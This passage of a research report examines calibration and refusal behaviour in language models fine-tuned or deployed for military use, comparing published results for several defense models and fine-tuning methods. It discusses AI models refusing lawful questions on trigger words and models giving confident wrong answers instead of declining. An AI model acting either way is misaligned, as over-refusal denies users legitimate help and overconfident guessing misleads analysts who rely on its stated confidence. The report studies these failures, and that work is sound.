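There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, saying the department needed more time to investigate. The dispute remains open, but by OpenAI's own account, the department proposed the clause.

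A model that refuses less often may be better or worse calibrated. Models may decline a question because the developer considers the subject dangerous or because the model lacks the information to answer. If a model declines four questions for the first reason and six for the second, a version trained to answer all ten might get three of the four right and one of the six. Despite its six wrong answers, that version would be perfectly calibrated on these questions if it stated 75% confidence on each of the four and about 17% on each of the six, but badly overconfident if it stated 90% on all ten.

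Training may not distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. Because "I can't help with that" and "I can't determine that from this report" are similar replies, a rater or reward model meant to penalize refusals could penalize both. The model would then learn to guess. Rewards for saying "I don't know" have reduced wrong answers in experiments, so a penalty would plausibly increase them. No published test shows that this has happened to a military version of ChatGPT. A supplier could also cut refusals by loosening a separate safety filter, without changing the model's probabilities.

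### What labs publish about calibration

In March 2023, OpenAI published a comparison of the calibration of GPT-4's base and tuned versions. No lab appears to have published such a comparison for its own commercial model since. The nearest equivalent from a large company is by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, who tested open models from other developers. Outsiders can't make the comparison for commercial models because they have no access to the base versions.

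Labs have sometimes published calibration results for tuned models alone. In *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and a smaller version of each to answer short factual questions and state their confidence as a percentage. All four were overconfident, and the larger model in each pair was better calibrated. Those models are now two years old. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched public reports for calibration results on more recent models and found none.

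Independent tests of newer commercial models, such as ConfidenceBench, use the public products, so a military buyer who relies on the results has to assume that its own version behaves the same way.

### How often models guess

The most recent comparison comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience test measures what models do when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

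hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

In the firm's tests of fall 2026, the rate ran from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures measure willingness to guess, not calibration. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions and 30% sure of its answers to another 50, and is calibrated on both groups. If one company sells a version that answers everything and another sells a version that declines whenever it is less than 90% sure, the first version guesses more often, but both are calibrated on the questions they answer.

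| | Answers everything | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 9% |
| ECE, if it states its real confidence | 0 | 0 |

The two versions have the same knowledge and are equally well calibrated, but the less cautious one has a hallucination rate eleven times as high. If the cautious version gave 100% confidence for each of its 50 answers, its ECE would rise to 0.10, making it the worse calibrated of the two, but its hallucination rate would still be 9%.

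Which version is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Answering everything produces 15 more right answers and 35 more wrong ones, so it is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 43% (15/35) of the benefit from a right one. Few intelligence questions are likely to meet that condition. But if the version that answers everything shows its 30% confidence in the extra answers, an analyst can discard them and keep the same 45 right and 5 wrong answers that the cautious version gives. Good calibration therefore lets the buyer choose the confidence threshold, a choice the vendor makes if the model doesn't indicate when it is guessing.

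The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that Google and OpenAI are making very different choices about when a model should answer. Part of the difference may come from ability, since a model that can't distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong can keep its rate low only by declining many it would have answered correctly. A model could score zero by declining everything, so buyers should also look at the number of correct answers. The two rates also cover different questions, because each is calculated only over those that the model failed to answer correctly.

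A buyer can't assume these rates hold for GenAI.mil. The latest versions publicly linked to the portal are Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the portal can also use web sources in its answers. A different version or web search could change how often a model guesses.

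## How are models fine-tuned for defense, and has anyone measured their calibration?

Accounts of the general chat versions on GenAI.mil don't mention training on military text, but developers have trained other models on it. Four of these are publicly documented: TRACLM, from the US Army; Defense Llama, from Scale AI; EdgeRunner 20B, from EdgeRunner AI; and Salute-LLM, from two South Korean universities and the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Three of the four developers published test results, all on answer quality. None of the four published a calibration result, and there is no known public measurement by anyone else. Armed forces or suppliers may have run tests that they haven't released.

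| Model | Starting model | Training on top of it | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 | RedPajama 3B, base | Continued pretraining | Accuracy |
| TRACLM-v2 | Llama 2 7B, base | Continued pretraining, then general instruction tuning | Accuracy |
| TRACLM-v3 | Mistral 7B, base | Instruction tuning | Accuracy |
| Defense Llama | Llama 3, version not stated | Fine-tuning, steps not stated | None |
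| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b, tuned | Instruction tuning | Errors relative to other models |
| Salute-LLM | Qwen3 8B, base | Continued pretraining, instruction tuning, DPO | Accuracy and graded answers |

The starting model matters because a tuned model has probably lost some calibration before it sees any military text.

### Three generations of an Army model

The Research and Analysis Center (TRAC), part of US Army Futures Command, saw the need for an Army model during a large experiment in October 2022, when its analysts used a small open model to summarize documents on classified networks. The model's output got worse when the text was full of jargon. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the three models that followed. The training text came from about 4,300 unclassified Army publications, which contain roughly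 82 million tokens.

TRACLM-v1 had only one pass of continued pretraining, so it remained a base model. For TRACLM-v2, TRAC switched to a larger base model, ran five passes over a cleaned version of the text, and then ran five passes of instruction tuning on Alpaca. Alpaca contains about 52,000 general questions and answers, and it harmed calibration more than any other dataset in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

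TRACLM-v3 dropped continued pretraining. TRAC used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct to turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, added about 300,000 general ones, and trained for three passes over the combined set. Mixtral had up to ten attempts to write an acceptable pair from each passage, and TRAC discarded the passage if they all failed. The military examples therefore probably include few questions that doctrine doesn't answer. No generation of TRACLM had preference tuning, though TRAC planned to try DPO later.

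To test the models, TRAC built MilBench, a set of five multiple-choice tasks. Four have 10,000 items each and test language skills on military text, such as choosing the missing word in a sentence. The fifth has 577 questions from officer courses. Accuracy on the officer questions rose from 31% for TRACLM-v1 to 58% for v2 and 70% for v3. Each generation started from a better base model, so the rise can't all come from the Army data. Mistral's instruction-tuned version of the 7B base model used for v3 got 61%, which suggests that the Army data did help. But Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct got 73% with no Army training.

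MilBench provides nearly all the information needed to measure calibration with an ECE or a Brier score, but Ruiz and Sell reported only accuracy. For each question, the software reads the model's five most probable next tokens, discards any that aren't valid answers, and takes the most probable one left. A screen for auditing results shows these probabilities next to whether the model got the question right. When Ruiz and Sell write about "calibrating" models for Army use, they mean adapting them to the subject.

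The same software would need a different prompt to compare a base model with a tuned one. The untuned Mistral 7B scored 0.7% on the officer questions, far worse than guessing, presumably because it rarely had an answer letter among its top five tokens. A few worked examples in the prompt would probably fix that.

The model most similar to TRACLM-v3 whose calibration has been measured is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but went through general instruction tuning and DPO. Ruiz and Sell asked both models some of the same questions. When asked about "retrograde" in a conversation about defensive tasks, Zephyr described the apparent backward motion of planets, while TRACLM-v3 correctly described an organized movement away from the enemy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that Zephyr's instruction-tuned version was much better calibrated than its DPO version. TRACLM-v3 was also trained without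 DPO, but its training data was so different that its calibration could be better or worse.

In response to some prompts, TRACLM-v3 confidently and wrongly states that OpenAI created it. Its developers traced this error to the general question-and-answer pairs in its tuning data, which included similar statements.

### Defense Llama

Much less is public about Defense Llama, which Scale AI described in a short announcement (*Defense Llama*, 2024). The model is for planning military or intelligence operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses. Scale AI built it on Meta's Llama 3, using data that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy. It is available only in controlled US government environments.

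In its announcement, Scale AI does not say whether it started from the base or the tuned version of Llama 3, how much text it used, or which training steps it ran. The model answers in the style and tone of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Scale AI could have taught that style through instruction tuning on example answers alone, or it could have added human feedback, a form of preference tuning. The choice matters because preference tuning harmed calibration more than instruction tuning did in several of the tests on open models.

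Scale AI promises "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses" but gives no accuracy or calibration figures. Writing in a style that uses phrases like "we assess with high confidence" is not evidence of calibration, because a model can learn where those phrases belong without being right more often when it uses them.

### EdgeRunner 20B

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that soldiers can run on a laptop without a network connection. The paper calls its starting point, gpt-oss-20b, "the base model", but gpt-oss-20b had already been tuned, so the results show the effect of tuning it again.

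The training data consisted of 1.6 million question-and-answer records based on military documents and websites. One language model summarized each document, a second wrote questions and answers from its sections, and a third accepted, repaired or rejected them. The pipeline also filtered out "uninformative responses", which may have removed some answers that expressed uncertainty. The final model was trained for ten passes through the data.

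The company made four sets of military test questions, ranging from 142 on cyber operations to 5,000 on general military knowledge. Another language model graded the free-text answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5 on each set at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven counted as ties, but only large differences would have been significant on the smaller sets. For example, the cyber comparison at medium effort counted as a tie even though EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5.

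The paper gives no military scores for gpt-oss-20b, so it doesn't show how much the extra training helped. It also compares the two models on six general benchmarks. The only significant loss in 18 comparisons was on grade-school math at low reasoning effort, where errors rose by about 29%. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, did not change significantly.

FitzGerald and colleagues didn't measure confidence or abstention, and they list measures of refusal as future work. The published scores aren't enough to estimate calibration even roughly, because the company released only ratios of error rates and kept the rates themselves secret. A model's error rate would at least show what its expected calibration error (ECE) would be if it were always 100% confident, since the two are then equal. The company also keeps the test questions secret, though it invites US service members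 and civil servants to ask for an audit.

A calibration test would be particularly useful for this model because it was fine-tuned from gpt-oss, one of the model families in which Müller and colleagues found polarization. Training on ten passes through military questions could have reduced or increased that polarization.

### SALUTE, step by step

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) is the best documented of the four projects because it reports results after every training step. The team started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and collected 8,119 doctrine and government publications from the US military. After removing near-duplicates, they had a language model score 15,000 passages for quality and military usefulness, trained a smaller model to predict those scores, and dropped the worst 15% of all passages. About 107 million tokens remained.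 They then continued pretraining the model with a single pass through this text and 10 million tokens of ordinary web text, added to limit forgetting.

Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, generated 255,000 question-and-answer pairs for instruction tuning. About 92,000 pairs came from doctrine and 164,000 from ten years of official defense news. The first two passes mixed these pairs with 939,000 general examples and the last pass with 100,000, so the military share rose from 21% to 72%.

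The last step was one pass of DPO on 19,000 defense pairs and 273,000 general ones. In the defense pairs, the preferred answer came from the instruction data, and Qwen3-30B wrote a worse one. Park and colleagues told it to leave out something important, be too general, confuse roles or equipment, or add "unsupported or overconfident claims". Pairs with that last defect train the model against overclaiming, but they are only some of the defense pairs, which make up just 6.5% of the total. The researchers also threw out any rejected answer that contained refusal-like phrases, so the defense pairs don't penalize "I don't know". They probably don't reward it either, since the preferred answers come from passages that answer the question.

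The general examples in SALUTE's instruction-tuning and DPO steps came from the training data for Tülu 3 8B. Huang and colleagues found more confident errors in that model after each training step. SALUTE therefore combines a recipe that has worsened calibration before with new defense data and a different base model.

Park and colleagues tested Salute-LLM on 973 multiple-choice questions, which Qwen3-30B wrote from passages held out of training. Accuracy rose from 72.0% for the base model to 78.5% after continued pretraining, 85.1% after instruction tuning and 86.0% after DPO. GPT-5 scored 92.2%. Qwen3-30B also wrote the training data, so Salute-LLM may have benefited from learning patterns in Qwen3-30B's writing. That can't fully explain its score, because Qwen3-30B itself scored only 78.1%.

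Other versions of the model skipped training steps. Instruction tuning without continued pretraining on doctrine reached 80.3%, and DPO raised that to 84.6%, only 1.4 points below the model trained with all three steps. On 2,638 open-ended questions, which another language model graded out of 100, the base model scored 56.0. Continued pretraining alone raised that to 60.7 and instruction tuning alone to 62.1. Combining the two gave 63.5, as did instruction tuning followed by DPO, and all three steps gave 64.5.

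The average on general benchmarks was 64.0 for the base model and 63.0 after continued pretraining. It was 61.7 after instruction tuning, or 61.1 for the version without continued pretraining. DPO raised these to 64.7 and 64.6. The averages for the tuned versions include a sixth test, of instruction following, that the base versions did not take. On the five tests they have in common, the average fell from 64.0 for the base model to 63.4 for the final model.

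Including general data in the instruction tuning also improved accuracy on the defense questions. With only defense examples, that accuracy was 81.6% instead of 85.1%, and the general average was 56.0. When the DPO step used only general pairs, accuracy on the defense questions fell to 84.1%, below its level before DPO.

A buyer might get part of the gain without further training. When Park and colleagues gave the ordinary tuned version of Qwen3 8B a search tool that found relevant passages for each question, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.9%, but each answer took about ten times as long.

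The paper and its appendices report no ECE, Brier score, AUROC or abstention rate, so we can't tell whether Salute-LLM is calibrated. The published accuracy figures are consistent with ECE on the multiple-choice test having either fallen or risen between the base and final models. If both models put 100% confidence on every answer, ECE would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.14 through better accuracy alone. If the base model was perfectly calibrated and only the final model put 100% confidence on every answer, ECE would have risen from 0 to 0.14.

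The DPO step added nine correct answers out of 973, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it also made the model noticeably more confident, as DPO did in Tülu 3, almost all of that extra confidence would be unjustified.

Park and colleagues plan to release their models to researchers who apply for access. If the release includes the versions from each training step, those researchers could use the 973 test questions to measure calibration before and after training on doctrine, instructions and preferences. The test has some flaws that would affect the result. Five defense practitioners reviewed a sample of 400 questions and accepted all of them, but a question could fail one criterion and still be accepted, and pass rates on individual criteria ranged from 87% to 97%. Any wrong answers in the key would make a model look more overconfident than it is.

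### Why TruthfulQA is no substitute

TruthfulQA is the closest thing to a measure of reliability in the SALUTE results. The base model scored 51.0, and the score was 48.6 after continued pretraining, 48.9 after instruction tuning and 52.3 after DPO. These changes may not mean that doctrine made the model less trustworthy and preference tuning reversed the effect.

TruthfulQA doesn't measure calibration, however, and the version Park and colleagues used can reward overconfidence. It gives the model a list of true and false answers to each question. The score is the share of the model's probability that goes to the true ones:

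score = P(true answers) / (P(true answers) + P(false answers))

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the one the model favors is true 60% of the time. If the score is the average probability assigned to the true answer, a calibrated model, which assigns its favored answer 60%, scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always assigns its favored answer 100% scores 0.60, although it is overconfident by 40 points. The 3.4-point rise after DPO could therefore come from better knowledge, sharper probabilities, or both.

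Scores that count only right and wrong answers ignore confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) includes TruthfulQA results for Llama 3.2 3B with two ways of measuring the model's confidence.

| Reading | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 54% | 0.372 | 0.30 |
| P(True) | 53% | 0.089 | 0.82 |

Accuracy is almost the same in both rows, but ECE differs by a factor of four. An AUROC of 0.30 is worse than chance, which means the model tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Accuracy does not measure this, so EdgeRunner 20B's stable TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence that its calibration stayed the same.

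### Military benchmarks that penalize "I don't know"

A benchmark's scoring can also discourage calibration. One SALUTE example is a question about why Secretary Hegseth considers a "blemish-free record" bad for military effectiveness. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer and received a low score. Park and colleagues interpret this as a failure to engage with the subject. But declining was correct, because Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, six months before Hegseth took office, so its training data could not have included the answer. Salute-LLM, which was trained on recent defense news, answered well. The benchmark rightly gives credit for that answer, but it gives no credit for declining when a model's training data doesn't cover the question.

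*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. It treats any reply that doesn't amount to A, B or C as a refusal and explicitly counts every refusal as a failure. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticize in general benchmarks. The paper reports accuracy for 20 general models, from 81% for Mistral 7B to 95% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, but does not test any defense-tuned models.

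Penalizing refusals makes some sense here because Johns and colleagues wanted to catch models that refuse lawful questions when words such as "engage" trigger a safety filter, and each question has an answer in the source text. The penalty had little effect on the scores, since no model refused more than nine questions. But the scoring doesn't distinguish a model that refuses because of a trigger word from one that refuses because it doesn't know the rule. Johns and colleagues recommend adding a separate checker that flags uncertainty and passes doubtful cases to a person. They did not measure whether the models' own confidence could identify those cases.

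*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 historical scenarios but reports no calibration result in its conclusion. It found that compressing models to 4-bit numbers, so that they fit on small devices, made their reasoning severely unstable. EdgeRunner AI compresses its model to a 4-bit format after training, so a buyer should test the calibration of the compressed version that soldiers will run.

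The researchers also found that performance collapsed when they degraded 40% of the information in a scenario. Missing information is normal in war, and a model can't be expected to be as accurate without it. A calibrated model would become less confident as its accuracy fell, which would warn a planner to rely on it less. To test this, researchers would only need to run the same scenarios and record the model's confidence in each answer.

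## When has fine-tuning on a specialist field restored calibration?

None of the four documented defense models has a reported calibration result, so the best evidence on whether further training helps comes from other subjects: school and medical exams, trivia, math, law and content moderation. In those subjects, supervised fine-tuning on questions with known answers has sharply reduced overconfidence in already tuned models. DPO and standard reinforcement learning have done much less. Most of their apparent improvement came from more accurate answers, while the models stayed about as confident as before.

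### How better answers can look like better calibration

Fine-tuning can lower a model's ECE without making its confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in every answer, and fine-tuning raises its accuracy from 72% to 86%, the scores of Salute-LLM's base and final versions on their defense test. Its ECE falls from 0.23 to 0.09 because its accuracy is now closer to 95%. Its AUROC stays at 0.5, so an analyst still can't use its confidence to find the errors.

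The problem shows up in AUROC but not in the Brier score, because the Brier score also falls, from 0.25 to 0.13. A rougher check using only published figures is to compare the fall in ECE with the rise in accuracy. If an overconfident model's confidence stays the same, its ECE falls by exactly as much as its accuracy rises. A larger fall means that its confidence has also dropped.

### Repairing finished chat models

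Xiao and colleagues started from finished chat models because earlier versions are often unavailable in practice. Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 2 7B and a version of Mistral 7B had been through DPO. They call the fourth model, Vicuna 7B, an RLHF model, but the only training they mention for it, on about 125,000 shared conversations, is instruction tuning.

The researchers trained the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three sets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

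Their simpler method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a question x with the correct letter y, the loss is

loss = −log P(y | x)

This fine-tuning uses the same log loss that calibrates base models, but applies it only to the answer letter. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering an overconfident model's confidence, even if the model learns no new facts.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with a fitted temperature | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy, before → after |
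|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62% → 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43% → 45% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62% → 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63% → 65% |

ECE fell by 10 to 17 points while accuracy rose by only 1 to 4, so higher accuracy explains little of the improvement in calibration. The models also kept their chat skills. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned models' responses better than the original models' in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

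On the unfamiliar ARC questions, ECE fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. This is encouraging, although ARC has the same four-option format as most of the training data.

Whether fine-tuning beats temperature scaling is much less certain. The table's ECE covers only the chosen answer. When ECE covered all four options, temperature scaling did better for every model on the familiar subjects. The ranking can also depend on the number of bins. With ten bins, Olmo 2's ECE on ARC was 0.023 after fine-tuning and 0.116 with temperature scaling. With 14 bins, the figures were 0.057 and 0.027. Xiao and colleagues report no AUROC or Brier score, so their results don't show whether the models' confidence got any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

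The best argument for retraining is that a temperature may not carry over to new subjects. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, work with the same four models and argue that a temperature chosen on one dataset often fails on another. The ARC results only partly support this. The temperature chosen on the exam mix still lowered ECE on ARC for all four models, but for Olmo 2 it removed only about an eighth of the error. Jin and colleagues instead train the model on labelled answers while adjusting a separate temperature for each token to spread the probabilities more evenly. They found this did better than the earlier fine-tuning method, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

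### What the added calibration term achieved

Xiao and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method. It applies the supervised loss to the text of the question as well as the answer, which they expected to teach the model more about the subject, and it adds a term that penalizes miscalibration. Each pass through the training data has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into groups by the probability the model gives to its favorite answer.
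2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each group.
3. Set a target for each question. The favorite answer gets the group's accuracy as its probability, and the other options share the rest in the order the model ranked them.
4. Train the model on the supervised loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the target.

For example, suppose the model assigns its top answer a probability of 80% to 90% on 200 questions, and that answer is correct on 120 of them. The target probability for the top answer is then 60% on all 200, and the other three options share the remaining 40%. The weight λ sets how much calibration counts relative to the supervised loss.

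The paper's main result, a fall in ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%, came from the simpler method without this term. Xiao and colleagues found that adding the term to that method made little difference, and they used it only when training on the question text. These are the results of that training with and without the term.

| Model | ECE and accuracy without the term | ECE and accuracy with the term (λ = 1) |
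|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.088, 90% | 0.090, 83% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.122, 83% | 0.047, 60% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.100, 88% | 0.099, 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.098, 91% | 0.098, 83% |

The term clearly improved calibration only in Vicuna, and it lowered that model's accuracy by 23 points. In the other three models, ECE barely changed and accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. With a weaker setting, λ = 0.4, ECE was higher in all four models than without the term. A stronger setting, λ = 1.8, reduced accuracy to below 50%.

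The left-hand results also show how high accuracy can lower ECE even if a model stays overconfident. Tülu 3's ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.088, but a model that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of only 0.10 if it were completely sure of every answer. Tülu 3 was therefore probably still close to certain about everything.

The accuracy gain is suspicious. A rise from 62% to 90% is large for training on only 3,000 questions, and little of it seems to have carried over to ARC, where Tülu 3's accuracy with the full method rose only from 78% to 80%. One possible explanation is that the training and test questions overlap.

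### The accuracy threshold

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between their two methods with a threshold. Let a* be the highest accuracy that a given kind of model can reach while its ECE is zero. Below a*, a model can in principle become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above a*, perfect calibration is out of reach by definition. They also prove that for any accuracy a, there is a model with

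ECE ≤ 2 × |a* − a|

If a* is 60%, for example, some model with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.20 or less. On their account, most preference-tuned models are below the threshold, so plain fine-tuning can restore their calibration, but heavy training on the question text pushes them above it.

The threshold is hard to use because nobody knows its value for any real model, and Xiao and colleagues leave the question open. It also limits only what training can produce. A user can still bring the ECE of the chosen answers to zero at any accuracy by replacing every confidence figure with the model's overall accuracy. The idea is useful as a warning that a developer who keeps training for accuracy may lose calibration that lighter training had restored.

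### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning and DPO

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) at Amazon tested whether any training on correct answers can repair calibration, or only supervised training. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, whose original tuning had ended with reinforcement learning, in three different ways on the same data. They used 5,000 examples from the training portion of each of seven benchmarks, which covered yes/no questions, news topics, common sense, math and trivia.

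One of the three methods was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. It samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. For tasks with fixed options, the researchers used answer probability as the measure of confidence. For math and trivia, they used a form of P(True), with "Yes" and "No" as the possible replies.

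| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, so nearly all the apparent improvement in calibration could come from better answers. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, but AUROC also fell. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, ECE fell by 12.9, and AUROC rose substantially.

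The clearest case is trivia, where supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 and raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91, although accuracy fell slightly, from 54% to 53%. After GRPO, by contrast, the model assigned almost zero confidence to the least confident 40% of its trivia answers, even though between 14% and 30% of them were right.

The repair made the confidence figures more useful. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% hardly changed how often the starting model looked things up (25% to 31% of questions), because few of its confidence figures fell between those values. The same change raised the repaired model's share from 2% to 84%. With the threshold at 70%, the repaired model looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the benefit of looking up all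 of them.

The set-up favored supervised fine-tuning. The supervised data included right and wrong answers for the model to judge, which is the same task used to measure its confidence on math and trivia, and the tests came from the same benchmarks as the training data. The DPO comparison was also weak for math and trivia because the "rejected" response was an empty string, so a model could satisfy the training by preferring any answer to none.

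The choice of example answers also affected accuracy. Accuracy on the math benchmark fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the researchers trained the model on the benchmark's worked solutions, but rose to 94.6% when they trained it on its own correct solutions.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with far less data. They trained tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation, where the model labels a message safe or unsafe. They tested each model on the dataset it had trained on and on a new one of the same kind. The results are averaged over the three sizes.

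| Test | Start: accuracy, ECE | Supervised: accuracy, ECE | GRPO: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, familiar set | 75%, 0.226 | 76%, 0.074 | 80%, 0.187 |
| Common sense, new set | 86%, 0.123 | 87%, 0.046 | 91%, 0.077 |
| Moderation, familiar set | 79%, 0.193 | 86%, 0.042 | 89%, 0.113 |
| Moderation, new set | 80%, 0.189 | 83%, 0.090 | 85%, 0.153 |

On all four tests, GRPO raised accuracy by more than it lowered ECE, so the models' average confidence must have stayed the same or risen slightly. A buyer who saw only the ECE column would think GRPO had repaired part of the damage.

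The researchers traced the problem to the reasoning that the GRPO models wrote before each answer. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and in about 95% or more of these responses the final answer had a probability above 99%, whether it was right or wrong. GRPO can only make some of a model's existing responses more likely, and almost none of them were cautious.

The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model changed its answer 92% to 100% of the time and was still almost certain. The probability a model assigns to its answer after reasoning therefore mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

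The supervised models answered immediately and the GRPO models reasoned first, so part of the difference in ECE may come from when the researchers measured confidence rather than from the training method. The researchers also used the test questions to pick the best checkpoint of each model, which makes all the trained versions look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the training objective is designed for it. Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss on the answer token that pushes the probabilities towards an even split whenever the answer is wrong. This gave a lower ECE than ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and test, with similar accuracy. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), models learned to estimate how preferences between responses are distributed, and reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score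 gave the lowest Brier score of the methods compared. The fault in standard GRPO is therefore its reward, which is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

All of these repairs use token probabilities, which many suppliers withhold. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) instead trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence more accurately. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had no access to the weights.

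The researchers asked the model each training question ten times and recorded how many of the answers agreed. They then measured how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and used that accuracy as the target confidence. For example, if answers that the model gave eight times out of ten were right only 35% of the time, their target was about 35%. The researchers added a little random noise to the targets and trained the model to give its most common answer with the target confidence. The training set had 2,000 expert-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), 2,000 grade-school math problems and 800 trivia questions.

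| Test | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 30% → 33% |
| Grade-school math | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 21% → 20% |
| Trivia | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 49% → 48% |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 69% → 68% |
| Law (new) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 58% → 62% |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 81% → 78% |

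Accuracy hardly changed on the first three tests, as expected when a model trains on its own usual answers, right or wrong, so the gains there are real improvements in confidence. But the starting figures make the problem look worse than it was, because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed. This cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 54% to about 31%. On the full set of questions, the same stated confidence would have been about 37 points too high instead of 61.

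Much less of the gain carried over to medicine and law. ECE fell by about a fifth in medicine and two-fifths in law, and AUROC rose by 0.04 and 0.05 respectively. These subjects were not entirely new to the model, since MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law. ECE got worse on TruthfulQA, possibly because the model had trained on questions it usually got wrong and had learned to be too cautious for a test where it is right 80% of the time.

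Steyvers and colleagues got better results from broader training, which also taught the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks lowered ECE to 0.15 in medicine and in law. Llama 3.1 70B did better, with 0.05 in medicine and 0.03 in law, although its ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.08 to 0.18. Narrower training was less effective. After training on trivia alone, GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.20 on MMLU-Pro, and its accuracy on the math problems fell from 21% to 6%.

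### What the successful repairs have in common

Nearly all of these experiments used short-answer questions with known correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much the answer key matters by training GPT-4.1 mini to state its raw level of agreement, without correcting for how often answers with that level of agreement were right. AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the three familiar tests was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The model could learn which answers were less reliable from its own consistency, but it needed the answer key to learn how often they were wrong.

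The tests were also close to the training data. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven benchmarks. ARC and the new datasets in the experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues had different questions but the same type of task. The tests in medicine and law were less similar to the training data, and on those GPT-4.1 mini kept only a small part of its improvement.

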